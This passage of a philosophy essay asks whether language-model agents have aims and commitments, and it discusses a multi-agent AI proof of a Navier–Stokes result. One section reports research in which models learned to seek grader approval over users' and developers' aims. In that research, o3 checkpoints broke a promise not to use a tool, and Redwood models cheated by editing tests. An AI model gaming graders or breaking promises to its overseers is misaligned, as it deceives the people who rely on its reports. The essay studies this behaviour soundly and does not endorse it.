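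An agent that learns of the crossing will usually apologise and redraw the leg. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether a model that explains itself in this way is taking part in Brandom's practice or only producing text that looks like reasons. He examines one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. By Brandom's standard, much depends on how the model responds when somebody challenges such an answer, since a speaker is also bound by how she repairs or withdraws what she said.

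Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, argues that sophisticated behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system can be understood in intentional terms. In his view, current models conform to regularities that resemble rules but do not follow rules, because they lack the standing of someone who is committed or entitled to anything. But a child also starts by conforming, and acquires that standing partly because adults correct her. People correct language models too, by rating their answers during training.

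Garfinkel's students treated the counsellor as committed to his advice when he was not, so a practice theorist needs more than correction and scorekeeping by others. A child can later accept blame, make amends and correct the adults who taught her. An agent can do some of this, such as pointing out that the sailor has misread a tide table. But if the boat hits the shoal, the sailor can seek compensation only from the company that supplied the agent, and it is unclear what holding the agent itself responsible would involve.

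Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, denies that Brandom's commitments and entitlements are analogous to obligations and permissions, and doubts that commitment is a normative concept at all. If being committed to a claim means only that the claim follows from what one has said, a language-model agent can be committed as easily as a person can.

Brandom's standard seems right for promises, but not for aims in general. A desert ant heads for its nest without undertaking any commitments. Similarly, even if the agent's sentence does not commit it to anything, the agent may still be planning to avoid the shoal.

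### Serving the sailor

Those who deny the agent any aim of its own can appeal to Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a modern version of his argument in *Transforming Agency*, concluding that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it does not sustain itself through its own activity, as an organism does, or generate its own goals. Human purposes can still give structure to the tasks it performs. On this view, the agent helps the sailor stay afloat, as a tide table would, but only the sailor wants to stay afloat.

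Unlike a tide table, a language model produces sentences such as "I will". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. The sentence about the shoal would then have no literal meaning, although the sailor could still learn from it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains this by arguing that we engage in make-believe when we treat a chatbot as a speaker, and that its text can inform us about the world in something like the way a scientific instrument does. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, by contrast, allows that a model's outputs can be true or false because of the intentions behind its design.

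New names are a problem for the idea that all the meaning comes from people. Suppose the shoal has no name on the chart, and the agent calls it "Hazard A" in its notes. No human writer has used "Hazard A" for that shoal. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the comparison of models with printing presses, which transmit what people wrote, but think that cases of new reference challenge it. These cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of the comparison could answer that the designers intended the model to name things, or that "Hazard A" refers to nothing until the sailor reads it. That may be true, but the agent used the name to keep track of the shoal while drawing the route, before the sailor read it.

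Training does not guarantee that a model will serve its designers' purposes, because it may select for something other than what they wanted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with natural selection and argue that it can give parts of the network functions, much as selection gave the bacterium's magnetosome its function on Millikan's account.

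### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' aims will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

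Models sometimes write openly about graders. When asked for a random odd number, a late version of OpenAI's o3 returned 4 because a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. But a model can act on a belief without writing about it, and its writing may not explain its behaviour. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs and measured the effect on their behaviour.

They used pairs of equivalent ways of writing the same code. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, for example. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which graders preferred comprehensions and some other party, such as users, preferred loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

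*gap* = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where *R* is how often the copy used comprehensions. If the first copy used them 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the users, and a model that ignored both, or chose at random, would have a gap near zero.

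The documents had to give two parties conflicting wishes because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and switched to using them.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports tests on models trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified that party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, not to their method.

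They then tested four versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed much less.

A further test, of honesty, required the agent to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. For an early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time and the second 24 per cent. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the difference between the copies had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

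Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. On comprehensions, one model's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The other model's gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

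The researchers found that changing the model's belief changed its behaviour. This is much better evidence of an aim than a coherent explanation would be, because on Taylor's definition purposive behaviour results from a desire and a belief. The preferences were invented, so a model that wrote comprehensions to satisfy them was pursuing something that did not exist, as Perry's pin-hunter does. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs are enough for this argument, because the experiment depends only on what the model does when they change.

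The experiment also doesn't require anyone to treat the model as committed to anything. A program can count loops and comprehensions. People made Python's rules, but whether the model's choice depends on the grader's supposed preference is a causal question. In the honesty test, only the description "breaking a promise" requires a social practice. Someone who doubted that a model can promise could still report that it wrote a certain sentence and then used the tool. The test can therefore establish purposive behaviour without settling whether the model belongs to a practice.

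It is less certain how specific an aim the method establishes. It compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, so some other influence may be stronger than the grader. It also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide what they would otherwise do. In separate tests, where the prompt simply stated the preferences, one model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that.

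These results make it harder to say that a model only serves its users' or developers' purposes, because late versions of o3 often acted against both. A follower of Jonas can compare these models with the torpedo that chases a noisemaker, which still has no purpose of its own. But anyone who makes that comparison accepts that the sailor may not be able to tell from his own wishes what the agent is directed at. If the agent has learned to favour whatever scores well, it may keep clear of the shoal only because it expects somebody to check.

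### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth motion could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The proof shows that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, as a vortex spirals inwards and stretches while its energy stays finite.

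OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Staff had some groups try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down. Agents could message others in their group, and they sent 2.7 million messages in solving the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

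A model called GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof and verifying it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If all mathematicians had vanished during those hours and the computers had kept running, the check would have given the same result. Whether Lean accepts a proof depends on rules that people wrote, but nobody has to be there to apply them.

"Solving the Millennium Prize problem" depends on people in another way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that humans still have to check that the statement verified in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. OpenAI's proof establishes version C of the official problem. If the institute had never posed the problem, the agents could have proved the same theorem, but they would not have solved a prize problem.

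Mathematicians also have standards for how to write a proof, and a correct proof can fail to meet them. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced results on closely related problems that he had obtained with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and the help of several AI models. They had a computer-checked proof for the equations without viscosity by 22 August. But Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

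The dispute over credit concerns matters that Lean does not check. Both teams relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge did with the company's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the controversy raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

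Suppose an agent had learned one of Buckmaster's ideas in training. It could then have used his idea without intending to use something of his, just as Anscombe's man can saw Smith's plank without knowing that it is Smith's. "Using his idea" would describe where a step in the proof came from. "Taking his idea without credit" also depends on a practice in which ideas belong to the people who had them first and others owe those people acknowledgement.

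Like the *Palau*'s navigation team, the agents divided up a problem, passed results to one another and adjusted their work when new information arrived, so Hutchins would probably have called them a cognitive system. If interpretationists are right about agents' intentions, some groups may also have met Bratman's conditions for shared intention. An agent could intend that its group find a proof, learn from messages that the others intended this too, and fit its own plans to theirs.

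However, members of a ship's crew also hold offices. When one sailor relieves another at the wheel, he takes over the duty as well as the task, and has to answer for what he does next. During the effort, OpenAI switched the agents to a better, newly trained version of the model, which took over the task but no duty. If an agent had stopped work, staff could have restarted or replaced it, but they could not have tried it for desertion, as the Navy tried Heywood.

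*Quasi-Sociality* (2023) considers whether future language models might be junior participants in joint actions between unequal partners. A small child is in a similar position when she helps her father bake a cake and he is responsible for the oven. The agents were more like that child than like a crew, because OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and answered for the result. The company also acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to solve the version with no viscosity and an outside force acting on the fluid. An agent could have written the same acknowledgement, but it would not have been giving up any claim of its own to have been first.
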